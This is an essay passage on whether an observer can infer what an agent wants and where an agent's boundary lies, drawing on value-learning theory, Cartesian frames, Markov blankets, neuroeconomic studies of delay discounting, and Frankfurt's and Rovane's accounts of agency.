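So a model with ten selves can accommodate almost any pattern with two mistakes. If the number of selves is limited, enough mistakes of the wrong kind could refute the model, but the limit must be justified independently of the choices the model is supposed to explain. Ambrus and Rozen therefore stress the need for reliable information about the number of selves. A model that gives Mara an evening self and a morning self can be tested, as long as it doesn't add a new self whenever she does something unexpected.

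### Can we predict someone whose goals we know?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would do but not what she wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who knows what an agent wants but has watched it only in some situations, and must predict its choices in a new one.

Bellot and colleagues are concerned with AI systems, but their mathematics applies to anything that fits their assumptions. They assume that the agent has a model of cause and effect in its world and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the observer can see how much utility each outcome brings, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it. These assumptions make the observer's task easier,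 and few people meet all of them. Even so, the observer often can't predict what the agent will choose in a new setting.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between an old and a new treatment, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Forty per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. If everyone gets the old treatment, half of this group recover, which is 20 per cent of all patients. If everyone gets the new treatment, the whole group recover, which is 40 per cent of all patients. (The labels "old" and "new" are only for convenience.)

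Suppose that every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for the 40 per cent whose blood pressure was already healthy. For the other 60 per cent, the data don't show how well either treatment works once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI's model might predict that all of them will recover, or none. It could therefore predict that anything from 20 to 80 per cent of all patients will recover with the old treatment, and from 40 to 100 per cent with the new one.

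The AI will certainly choose the new treatment only if its advantage is positive even in the worst case. This worst case is

lowest advantage = H(new) − [H(old) + (1 − H)],

where H is the proportion of patients whose blood pressure was healthy before the drug, and H(new) and H(old) are the proportions of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and recovered with each treatment. Here it is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The greatest possible advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since the range from −0.4 to 0.8 includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't say which treatment the AI will choose.

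The observer can do better when the new situation resembles one that was common before. If 90 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and H(new) were 0.8 and H(old) were 0.3, the lowest possible advantage would be 0.8 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. The AI would then choose the new treatment under every model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same data can improve on this test. Whenever the test fails to rule out either choice, there are two models that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite decisions.

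Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, this one can narrow the range by watching the agent in more settings, because the missing information is about the policy. But if the agent and the observer know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the old behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

The range also widens if the agent's goal differs somewhat from the one the observer can see. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, and it counts a patient as healthy in at least 90 per cent of the cases the observer counts as recoveries. The new treatment's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. This is closer to the position of an observer who can see what Mara buys but not how much she wanted it.

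### Don't people already know what others want?

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Almost anyone would choose the intended explanation of Mara over the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. People must therefore share some assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions are normative, and observed behaviour alone could not have established them.

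This makes the objection encouraging, though it doesn't refute the theorem. If people manage well enough in daily life, then some workable set of normative assumptions exists. But agreement between observers doesn't show that they are right, since two who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the wrong answer. Observers may also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Their paper includes no new measurements of how well people read each other, and one of the NIPS reviewers criticised the draft for its lack of human data.

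Mara can't settle the matter by saying what she wants, because speaking is also behaviour. An observer who models her as a perfect planner can explain the remark "I'd rather not eat doughnuts" by assuming that she gets a reward for saying it. To treat the remark as evidence about whether she wants doughnuts, the observer has to make the sensible but normative assumption that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind.

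### Ruling out the absurd pairs

A more practical response is to rule out the absurd explanations. An observer could assume that people want something, which excludes the indifferent Mara, and that they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which excludes the perfect and perverse Maras. Hardly anyone would object to these assumptions, but both are normative because they restrict what can count as a preference or a mistake.

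They also rule out too little. An observer could combine two degenerate explanations, treating Mara as a perfect planner in the evening and a perverse one at the counter. She would then want something, and would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, but the explanation would be no more sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar mixture to argue against the suggestion that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. They also consider measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs, but these don't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

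The reversed explanation is even harder to rule out by inspection, because it has the same structure as the intended one. Assuming that people are right more often than they are wrong doesn't settle the choice without a further assumption about how to count, or about which of Mara's decisions to trust. In the intended explanation, she is right about the route and wrong about the doughnut, and the reversed one says the opposite. If the observer counts kinds of situation, the two explanations tie. If the observer counts occasions, the intended explanation wins, because Mara chooses a route every evening and rarely reaches the counter.

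With enough assumptions of this kind, more behaviour does become informative, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones will be enough for data to supply the rest. But more data can also make an observer more confident in a mistake. Someone who assumes that Mara chooses what she wants at the counter, apart from random slips, will become surer with every purchase that she wants the doughnuts.

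### Looking inside the head

Brain evidence is a more serious challenge, because two people can behave identically for different internal reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

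Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were running a computer program, reading it could settle the question. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above a half. The other would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Reading the program can therefore provide evidence that an observer couldn't get from her policy alone.

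The observer still has to know what the parts of the program stand for. If the quantity labelled "chance of winning" were her chance of losing, the program that seemed to aim at winning money would be aiming to lose it. A brain doesn't come with labels, so the observer has to work out which activity represents a belief and which represents a want. Suppose a scanner showed a signal in Mara's brain that grew stronger as she neared the bakery and reliably preceded a purchase. The signal would help explain how she comes to buy doughnuts. But treating it as a measure of what she wants, rather than of a craving that keeps her from getting what she wants, would be a normative assumption.

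## Which choices remain open when the boundary is drawn?

An observer has to decide whether a part of Mara's brain belongs to the agent before asking whether a signal there is a want or a craving. A simpler case shows how much depends on such decisions.

A woman is playing a driving game in which every right turn earns a point and every left turn earns nothing. She always intends to turn right, but one time in five her hand slips and pushes the stick the other way. If her hand is part of the agent, her actions are the movements of the stick. Her policy is then faulty, because she turns right only 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 points per turn, when always turning right would earn 1. If her hand is part of the environment, her actions are her intentions. Her policy of always intending to turn right is then optimal, because the environment reverses a fifth of her choices and intending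 to turn left would earn only 0.2 points per turn.

The car turns the same way under both descriptions, but she scores differently on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Her score for wanting right turns is 0.19 if the slip is inside the agent and 0.69, the maximum with two options, if it is outside. A coach who puts the slip inside will tell her to concentrate, while one who puts it outside will look for a better joystick.

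She can still make mistakes when the slip is placed outside her boundary. Suppose she could hold the stick with both hands, and knew that this would halve the slips. Using both hands would earn her 0.9 points per turn, so using one would be a mistake even if her hand is counted as part of the environment. The observer therefore has to decide which actions were open to her, as well as where to draw her boundary.

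### What depends on the boundary

The same ambiguity affects computer programs that learn from rewards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives the example of a program that shrinks each screen of an Atari game before choosing a move. An engineer can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game without changing how the program plays. The average score of a fixed policy from the start of the game doesn't change either, since anyone can estimate it by playing many games. But the optimal policy and the score it would achieve can change.

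Jiang shows that the Bellman error also depends on the boundary. This error is the gap between the value a learner gives an action and the value it should give, which is the expected reward plus the discounted value of acting well afterwards. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The learner expects 0.5 in both. This estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time if the agent can perceive which situation it is in, but exactly right if the boundary hides the difference, because the expected reward is then 0.5.

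People's beliefs can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a man's bus is always late on wet days and on time on dry ones. Every morning, he gives it a 50% chance of being on time. His estimate is perfect if the weather isn't among the things he perceives, but badly wrong if it is.

At the most extreme boundary Jiang considers, every chance event is settled in the environment before the agent starts, as if the driving game had a hidden list of the slips to come. An ideal player who could read the list would intend to turn left whenever a slip was due and earn 1 point per turn. The woman's policy is faulty again by that standard, although Jiang points out that no realistic agent could see such a list.

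Watching an agent that perceives more than we do can also be misleading. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a player's earlier moves can make it more likely to be behind the left one. An expert who can see through the doors always wins, so he has no reason to make those moves. A beginner who can't see through the doors needs the moves but can't learn them by watching the expert. Jiang uses a formal version of this case to show that an optimal agent's behaviour can be useless as a guide for a learner who perceives less.

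An observer can predict what someone will do, and how well it will turn out, without deciding where the agent's boundary lies, but an observer who calls that behaviour a mistake is assuming a boundary.

### Where does an action begin?

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides the interaction between agent and environment into four steps. The environment gives the agent an observation, the observation leads to an internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. The driver's slip occurs in the third step if her action is moving the stick, and in the fourth if her action is intending to move it. Perception is ambiguous in a similar way. When a short-sighted man greets a stranger as a friend, the error occurs in the second step if his eyes count as part of the agent. If they count as part of the environment, the agent receives a blurred observation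 and the error occurs in the first step.

In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Wentworth argues that nothing in the world is exactly a person's output channel. He imagines an AI system that learns what its operator wants from what she types. When a cat walks across the keyboard, the system sometimes treats the result as a message from her. Its engineers add a filter that removes the cat's typing, along with some confusing but important messages from the operator. Better devices would only move the problem. Being uncertain about where the channel is doesn't help either, because there is no true channel to find.

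Mara's order at the bakery counter may be a less clear output than it seems. The shop assistant may reach for a doughnut when he sees her come in, and she may take it without a word to avoid a fuss. The sale then depends on both his habit and her silence.

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that output channels do exist, but people lack one that nobody can tamper with. This is a fair point about keyboards, which an owner can lock away from cats, but it is less helpful for people, because hunger and drink can change what someone says without anyone touching the channel. Another reader expected machines to learn the common sense people use in such cases. Wentworth replied that we can know people are able to solve a problem without knowing how to build the solution into a machine.

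### How long, and in how much detail?

The modeller has to choose a time span. Wentworth points out that some people drink in order to lose their inhibitions. Their drunken choices look like those of an impaired agent if the modeller considers only the party, but over the whole evening they may be part of a plan made while sober, so ignoring them might be a mistake. Over longer periods, a person's values may change too. If a woman of 25 commits herself to a savings plan that she resents at 40, an observer can describe one agent who changed her mind or two agents, the younger of whom has bound the older.

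The time span can also determine whether there is an agent at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

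The same reasoning applies to shards. Suppose the bakery's doughnuts stopped tasting sweet but smelled the same. Mara's craving would still arise the next morning, so the craving alone wouldn't be an agent. It would probably fade after a few months of eating these doughnuts, so the craving and the learning that shapes it might together count as an agent.

The modeller also chooses the level of detail. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common type of learning program in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses these predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents, since the actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A model that leaves out the predictions and their accuracy contains a single agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

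They do reject a third model, in which the critic is an agent but the actor is only a mechanism, because it would wrongly imply that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. Several ways of dividing a system can therefore be correct, though not all of them are.

### How many environments must the model cover?

A forum essay uses the example of a thermostat to argue against looking for people's true wants. The thermostat seems to want the whole house warm until someone blocks the upstairs vents. As the observer considers more environments, the description eventually becomes a rule that the thermostat raises the output when the sensor's voltage is below the voltage set by the dial.

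The essay applies the same argument to people. In the environment of our distant ancestors, a man behaves as if he wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Offered Doritos, he eats those instead, so he now seems to want whatever tastes good. If someone injects him with heroin, he behaves as if he wants more heroin, which the observer needs anatomy and chemistry to predict. As the model is extended to cover more situations, it becomes more mechanical and less like an agent. The essay concludes that his true values aren't found at any one of these levels.

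This seems right about heroin, but too strong about every widening. When the bakery closes, an agent model of Mara predicts her route better than a table of her habits. Agent models tend to do well when the consequences of a person's actions change and she can find out. They do badly when something alters the person herself, as a drug does. Unlike Mara, a thermostat fails even when only the consequences change.

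An observer can also keep the agent model by adding exceptions to it. Perhaps Mara avoids doughnuts except when she can smell one, has had a bad meeting or is celebrating her birthday. With each exception, the model fits more of her behaviour but becomes a poorer summary of it, and the observer can't tell from her behaviour how many exceptions are too many.

What someone seems to care about can depend on how much complexity the observer tolerates in an explanation. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. The simple explanation is that she cares about the world itself. But she might care only about her experiences, and intensely dislike the experience of entering the simulation. This explanation fits her behaviour equally well but is more complex, because it needs a special exception.

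A reader of the thermostat essay replied that anyone who builds a model of people already has wants. Someone who builds an AI system wants something from it, and is therefore an agent with respect to that thing. The reader argued that a critic who says it would be bad for such a system to assume that people want things can only mean that it would lead to something people don't want. The reader added that people who merely reacted to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats, so a model that reduces people to thermostats leaves out the people who make such models.

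The essay's author agreed that people want things in the everyday sense, and denied only that their physical state determines one privileged set of wants. He said he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible. He also suggested that a psychological model might divide wanting among several parts and still reproduce everything people say about what they want.

The reply gives us a good reason not to drop wants altogether, at least while deciding what a model is for. But it doesn't tell us where to draw the boundary. The observer who models Mara has wants, and she presumably does too, but this leaves open whether her craving is one of them. (Whether her own view of the craving should decide the matter is a separate question.)

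### Is there an agent at all?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices like these. They take four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that whether each one holds depends on the observer's commitments.

The first condition is that the system has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. A blind man's cane might be part of him while he feels his way along a pavement, but not while he is looking for it in the hall.

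The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it hardly counts as acting. An observer needs a set of possible causes to say where an action comes from, and a different set can give a different answer.

The system must also have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Since behaviour alone never rules out a reward function, an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones like this.

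Finally, the system must adapt. A woman who takes an umbrella whenever it rains adapts to the weather, but she also follows one fixed rule. An observer has to decide whether a change in her action counts as adapting, or whether the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but someone who wants to know when she will arrive has a good reason to choose the ground. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that an observer might choose whatever predicts or explains best, as Dennett would. They don't yet have a formal proof of their claim or a settled rule for choosing. The claim also matters more for some systems than for others. Whole people reliably count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because people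 usually change what they do when told that its consequences have changed, but it is much harder to say whether a craving does.

### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turned their definition into a procedure for finding agents. In their example, a mouse starts between two squares. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of

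0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 for going left.

An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its choice is a decision. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The mouse should then reverse its choice again. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop caring about the ice. This shows that it wants the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means. MacDermott and colleagues' later measure can't reliably make this distinction.

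We could try the procedure on the woman playing the driving game. If her hand slipped four times in five and she knew it, she would presumably start intending to turn left, so the procedure would label her intention as the decision and the slip as part of her environment. But this result depends on including her intention in the model. If the model contains only the car's turns, the procedure labels those turns as her decisions, which puts the slip inside the agent.

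Leaving out what someone wants has a similar effect. If Mara avoids doughnuts for her health, but the model includes only the doughnuts, the procedure will label them as something she cares about for their own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the modeller chooses. They give some advice, such as including only variables that someone could both measure and change, but no method that settles the choice.

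MacDermott and colleagues make a related criticism. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent if the model has separate variables for how the mouse decides and how the world responds. It finds none if the modeller leaves these out, even though the two models are essentially the same.

The proof that the procedure works also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which weak agents often don't. Two of the procedure's known failures matter for divided people. It merges agents that share a goal, so it would count two parts of a person that both wanted a quiet evening as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose policy benefits it only by influencing what another agent chooses, so it might not detect an evening planner whose threats matter only because the morning self takes them seriously.

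### Markov blankets

Another proposal looks for the boundary in the statistics of a system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about one side from the other:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

A person's blanket might consist of her senses, through which the world affects her, and her muscles, through which she affects the world.

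Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), anything that exists has a Markov blanket, and an observer can describe that thing as making a simple kind of inference about its surroundings. Some philosophers have used blankets to say where a mind ends. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) cites one such proposal, by Kirchhoff and Kiverstein.

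But a system can have many blankets. Suppose a street leads Mara to a smell, the smell causes a craving, the craving moves her hand, and the hand movement completes a purchase. If each step depends only on the one before, the smell and the hand movement form a blanket around the craving, and the smell and the purchase form another around the craving and the hand movement. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these blankets, if either, is the boundary of an agent.

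Bruineberg and colleagues make a more general criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a scientist's model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. A successful model can justify Pearl blankets, but Friston blankets need extra philosophical premises. They also distinguish a scientist who uses a model to make inferences about a system from a system that makes inferences itself. Ramstead (2021) challenges both distinctions in *The empire strikes back*. The challenge to the second draws on instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools rather than literal descriptions. This may defend the use of blankets in science, but if a blanket is a tool, the modeller still has to choose one that suits the purpose.

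Other critics, Raja and colleagues, argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that nearly all systems with enough variables have one, in an appropriate sense. It allows "soft" blankets that don't completely seal off the inside, which may help with systems like candle flames, whose matter is constantly replaced. If the reply is right, blankets are even less useful for finding agents, because almost everything has one.

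### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, don't try to discover the boundary. They offer a way to write it down, so that one can compare different boundaries. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's possible acts and a column for each state of the environment. Each cell contains the world that results. With the slip in the environment, the driving game has this frame:

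| | Hand is steady | Hand slips |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to turn right | Right turn | Left turn |
| Intend to turn left | Left turn | Right turn |

With the slip inside the agent, the acts are turning right and turning left, and a single column is enough. The agent can now guarantee a right turn, which it couldn't before. But the woman still turns left one time in five. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can freely choose any of its acts, so we can't use their framework to determine whether she really can turn right every time.

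The modeller also chooses the list of possible worlds, and its level of detail can create or remove a choice. If the list records only whether Mara gets to work, both of her routes lead to the same world, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat acts that always have the same results as one act. If the list also records what she eats, which depends on her route, she has two acts.

Frames can represent agents within agents, such as the sales department of a company. They can also represent commitments. A person who has made a commitment has fewer options, so a frame can treat her as a subagent of her earlier self. Mara on route B is a subagent of Mara the evening before, whether or not they disagree about doughnuts. This sense of "subagent" is weaker than one that requires a part with its own beliefs and wants, since a frame describes what an agent can do and needn't include what it wants.

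### The choices side by side

Each row of the table gives two defensible answers to one of the modeller's choices:

| Free parameter | One answer | Another answer | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which processes are inside | Mara's craving is part of her | It is part of her surroundings | Whether buying a doughnut is something she does |
| What counts as perceiving and acting | The driver acts by moving the stick | She acts by intending to move it | Whether a left turn is her mistake |
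| Time span | One morning at the bakery | The months in which the craving formed | Whether the craving adapts to its results |
| Level of detail | The actor and critic are separate | Together they are one decision-maker | How many agents there are |
| Range of environments | Days when the bakery may be shut | Days when a drug may alter Mara | Whether goals or mechanisms predict better |
| Complexity tolerated | One goal without exceptions | One goal with many exceptions | Whether unusual choices are errors or preferences |

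## Can brain evidence or a person's own judgement fix the boundary?

To find out whether Mara's craving is part of her, an observer could examine her brain or ask her. If cravings and plans came from separate brain systems, the observer might draw the boundary between them. If Mara regarded the craving as foreign, the observer might accept her judgement and leave the craving outside the boundary.

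### Two systems or one value signal?

The best-known claim of such a division in the brain concerns present bias. People with present bias give extra weight to what happens now, so they reverse their plans when the moment comes. Someone might take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but prefer $11 in a year and a day to $10 in a year. Economists often describe this with two numbers, β and δ. A reward of size u is worth u if it arrives today, and

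β × δ^t × u

if it arrives t days from now. The number δ makes value fall gradually with time, while β, if it is below 1, marks down everything that isn't immediate. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is so close to 1 that a single day makes no difference. Tomorrow's $11 is then worth $8.80 today, so she takes the $10. A year in advance, β shrinks both sums equally and she prefers the $11.

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen proposed that β and δ reflect two brain systems. They scanned 14 people with fMRI, which infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Each person chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the experimenters paid out one of the choices.

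Some regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Regions in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which are associated with deliberation, responded to every choice, and more strongly to difficult ones. When people chose a larger sum later over money that day, the deliberative regions were more active than the reward regions. When they took the money that day, the two sets of regions were about equally active. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the result to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes.

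Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, reported a single value signal instead. Ten participants chose between a fixed immediate sum and a later sum whose size and delay varied. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to calculate how much each delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, the regions that supposedly favoured immediate rewards, rose and fell with the value of the delayed sums.

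A single value signal could also explain much of the 2004 result, since money today is usually worth more to people than money later. The 2004 study tried to correct for this, but assumed that everyone discounts the future at a constant 7.5 per cent a week. Suppose someone's valuation really falls steeply at first, so that $20 delayed by D days is worth 20 / (1 + 0.05 × D) dollars to her:

| When the $20 arrives | Worth at 7.5 per cent a week | Worth if value falls steeply at first |
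|---|---|---|
| Today | $20 | $20 |
| In two weeks | $17 | $12 |
| In four weeks | $15 | $8 |

The correction would remove only $3 of the real $8 drop over the first two weeks, so the remaining $5 would look like a special response to immediate money.

But one result is also hard to explain with the theory of a single value signal. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), people saw rewards with different delays but didn't have to choose between them. Their medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum responded no differently to rewards 10 days and 100 days away. On the steep curve above, $20 would be worth about $13 if delayed 10 days and $3 if delayed 100, so a value signal should have differed noticeably. The participants may have ignored the delays, since they had no decision to make.

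*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012) points out that Kable and Glimcher also assumed a single valuation process and didn't try to separate its components. The review describes a later experiment by Pine and colleagues, in which the size of a reward, its delay and its overall value each correlated with activity in a partly different set of brain regions. All three sets overlapped in one part of the striatum. The brain might therefore do several calculations and combine the results.

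### What the later scans found

*A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) combined 80 fMRI studies with a total of 3,235 participants. For each point in the brain, it counted the studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres. If there were separate impulsive and patient systems, the reward regions should be more active when people choose the sooner sum, and the deliberative regions when they choose the later one.

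| What the studies looked for | Studies reporting peaks | Highest share with a peak in the same place | Studies that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that rises with a reward's value | 24 | 62.5 per cent | 2 |
| More activity when choosing the sooner sum | 14 | 28.6 per cent | 20 |
| More activity when choosing the later sum | 24 | 37.5 per cent | 15 |

The value signal appeared where Kable and Glimcher had found it, but neither prediction about choices was confirmed. The strongest cluster for choosing the later sum was in the motor cortex. Most of the studies that contributed to it had participants press a button with the right middle finger for the later sum and the right index finger for the sooner one, so the cluster may reflect finger movements.

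This is strong evidence against a simple contest between an impulsive system and a patient one, though Kable co-wrote the paper and has a stake in the question. Part of the 2004 result survives, since four of the nine relevant studies found more activity in the same part of the medial prefrontal cortex when an immediate reward was on offer, but both theories predict that. Lakhani and colleagues also left out studies that look for patterns across many points in the brain. One of these, *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* (2023), found patterns in both sets of regions that distinguished sooner choices from later ones. The choices may therefore differ in ways that a search for peaks in activity misses.

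Even a single brain region that tracks value could contain competing values. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals* (2023), 35 people alternated between a task in which colour predicted rewards and one in which movement did. Activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex reflected both what an object was worth in the current task and what it would have been worth in the other. The two values competed, and signs of the competition appeared in people's behaviour.

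A shared brain region also doesn't prove that a person has a single scale of value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, accept that the same regions track the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and scenery, but they doubt that people can compare everything in a common currency. In their example, a university must choose between two candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching are different kinds of value, the university has no exchange rate for deciding whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

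Walasek and Brown argue that people then have to rely on rankings, which leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a panel is comparing three candidates, Ann, Bea and Cal, and prefers whichever of any two ranks higher on more criteria. The order is Ann, Bea, Cal for research; Bea, Cal, Ann for teaching; and Cal, Ann, Bea for administration. The panel therefore prefers Ann to Bea, Bea to Cal, and Cal to Ann. One person who chose this way would also have circular preferences, even if a single region of her brain responded to the value of every candidate.

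### Why a brain map leaves the owner open

Brain scans can show that two systems are separate, but not whether the agent's boundary runs between them. Even if later research vindicated the two systems and found that Mara's craving and her evening planning had no brain region in common, the scans would still fit all three candidates for the agent in her walk to work. The agent could be the whole person, who has both systems. It could be the planner, who has to live with the craving as other people live with a bad knee. Or each system could be a separate agent.

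To conclude that the craving isn't Mara's, the observer needs a further premise, such as that a person is the part of her that deliberates. This is a claim about what people are, and no brain scan could confirm it. It may also exclude too much from the person. If Mara's reward regions are active when she enjoys her daughter's company, an observer who treats those regions as part of her environment must also treat that enjoyment as outside her.

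Brain and behavioural evidence can still count against a particular decomposition. The 2004 study cites research in which heroin addicts who were craving the drug discounted both delayed heroin and delayed money more steeply. If Mara's craving similarly made her impatient about money, a model that treats it as a shard affecting only her choices about doughnuts would be wrong. An observer who learned this about the craving's effects would still not know whether the craving belongs to her.

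### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test of ownership that doesn't depend on where in the brain a desire comes from. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguishes having a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take any.

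Frankfurt then describes an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict might have the same two desires and not care which wins. Frankfurt calls someone like this a wanton, and thinks such an addict has made neither side of the conflict his own.

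By this test, Mara's craving is outside her boundary if she wants it not to move her to act. Her remark that she would rather not eat doughnuts isn't quite enough to show this, since it might only express a competing desire. Her choice of route B is better evidence, because she accepts a longer walk to keep the craving from determining what she eats.

The obvious objection is that wanting to be moved by a desire is itself a desire. Suppose Mara also wishes that worry about her weight had less influence on her, including on her wish to resist doughnuts. Someone could ask whether this wish is really hers, then ask the same about any wish she has about it, and so on without end. Gary Watson raised this objection in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that a desire doesn't gain special authority merely by being about another desire.

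Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. He later compared this to checking a sum, where someone who sees no reason to expect a different answer can stop, although she could always check again. The comparison works well if Mara's view would stay the same however long she reflected. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone is satisfied with it, and people can be satisfied with their attitudes for poor reasons. A woman brought up to think ambition unseemly may disown hers without any inner conflict.

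Watson suggested looking at what a person judges worth wanting, rather than at her desires about her desires. That avoids the regress, but the woman's upbringing could have shaped her judgements as easily as her desires. An observer who uses either test must still decide which of a person's attitudes count as her own, and that choice is another free parameter.

### One human, several agents

Carol Rovane starts from deliberation instead of desire. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. Such an agent tries to remove contradictions from its beliefs, rank its preferences and act on its judgement of what would be best, all things considered. It needn't succeed, but it has to treat an unresolved conflict as its own failure.

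This definition doesn't require one agent for each human body. A man could contain two agents if he had two personalities that deliberated separately and each regarded the other's promises as somebody else's. Several people can also form one agent. Two business partners might pool what they know, agree on a single ranking of the firm's aims and ask only what the firm should do. They could then form one agent for decisions about the business, although each might remain a separate agent at home.

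Rovane's view can put Mara's boundary in a different place than Frankfurt's does. If Mara treats her enjoyment of doughnuts as something she must weigh against her health, the craving gives her one of the considerations she deliberates about. Buying a doughnut against her overall judgement is then her own failure rather than an intrusion from outside. But if Mara in the evening only tries to outmanoeuvre Mara in the morning, and each reasons from her own aims without trying to reconcile them, there may be two agents. The craving can't be one of them, because it doesn't deliberate.

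If an agent must already exist to make the commitment to unity, the commitment can't be what sets the agent's limits. Rovane's answer is that the effort to reason as one brings the agent into existence, much as a band forms when its members start playing together. That avoids the circle, but it leaves the boundary vague when the effort is patchy. Mara may reconcile all her aims when she plans her finances and not try to at breakfast. She also needs a reason to unify her life, and some of her projects may not require her to.

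### Why some urges feel foreign

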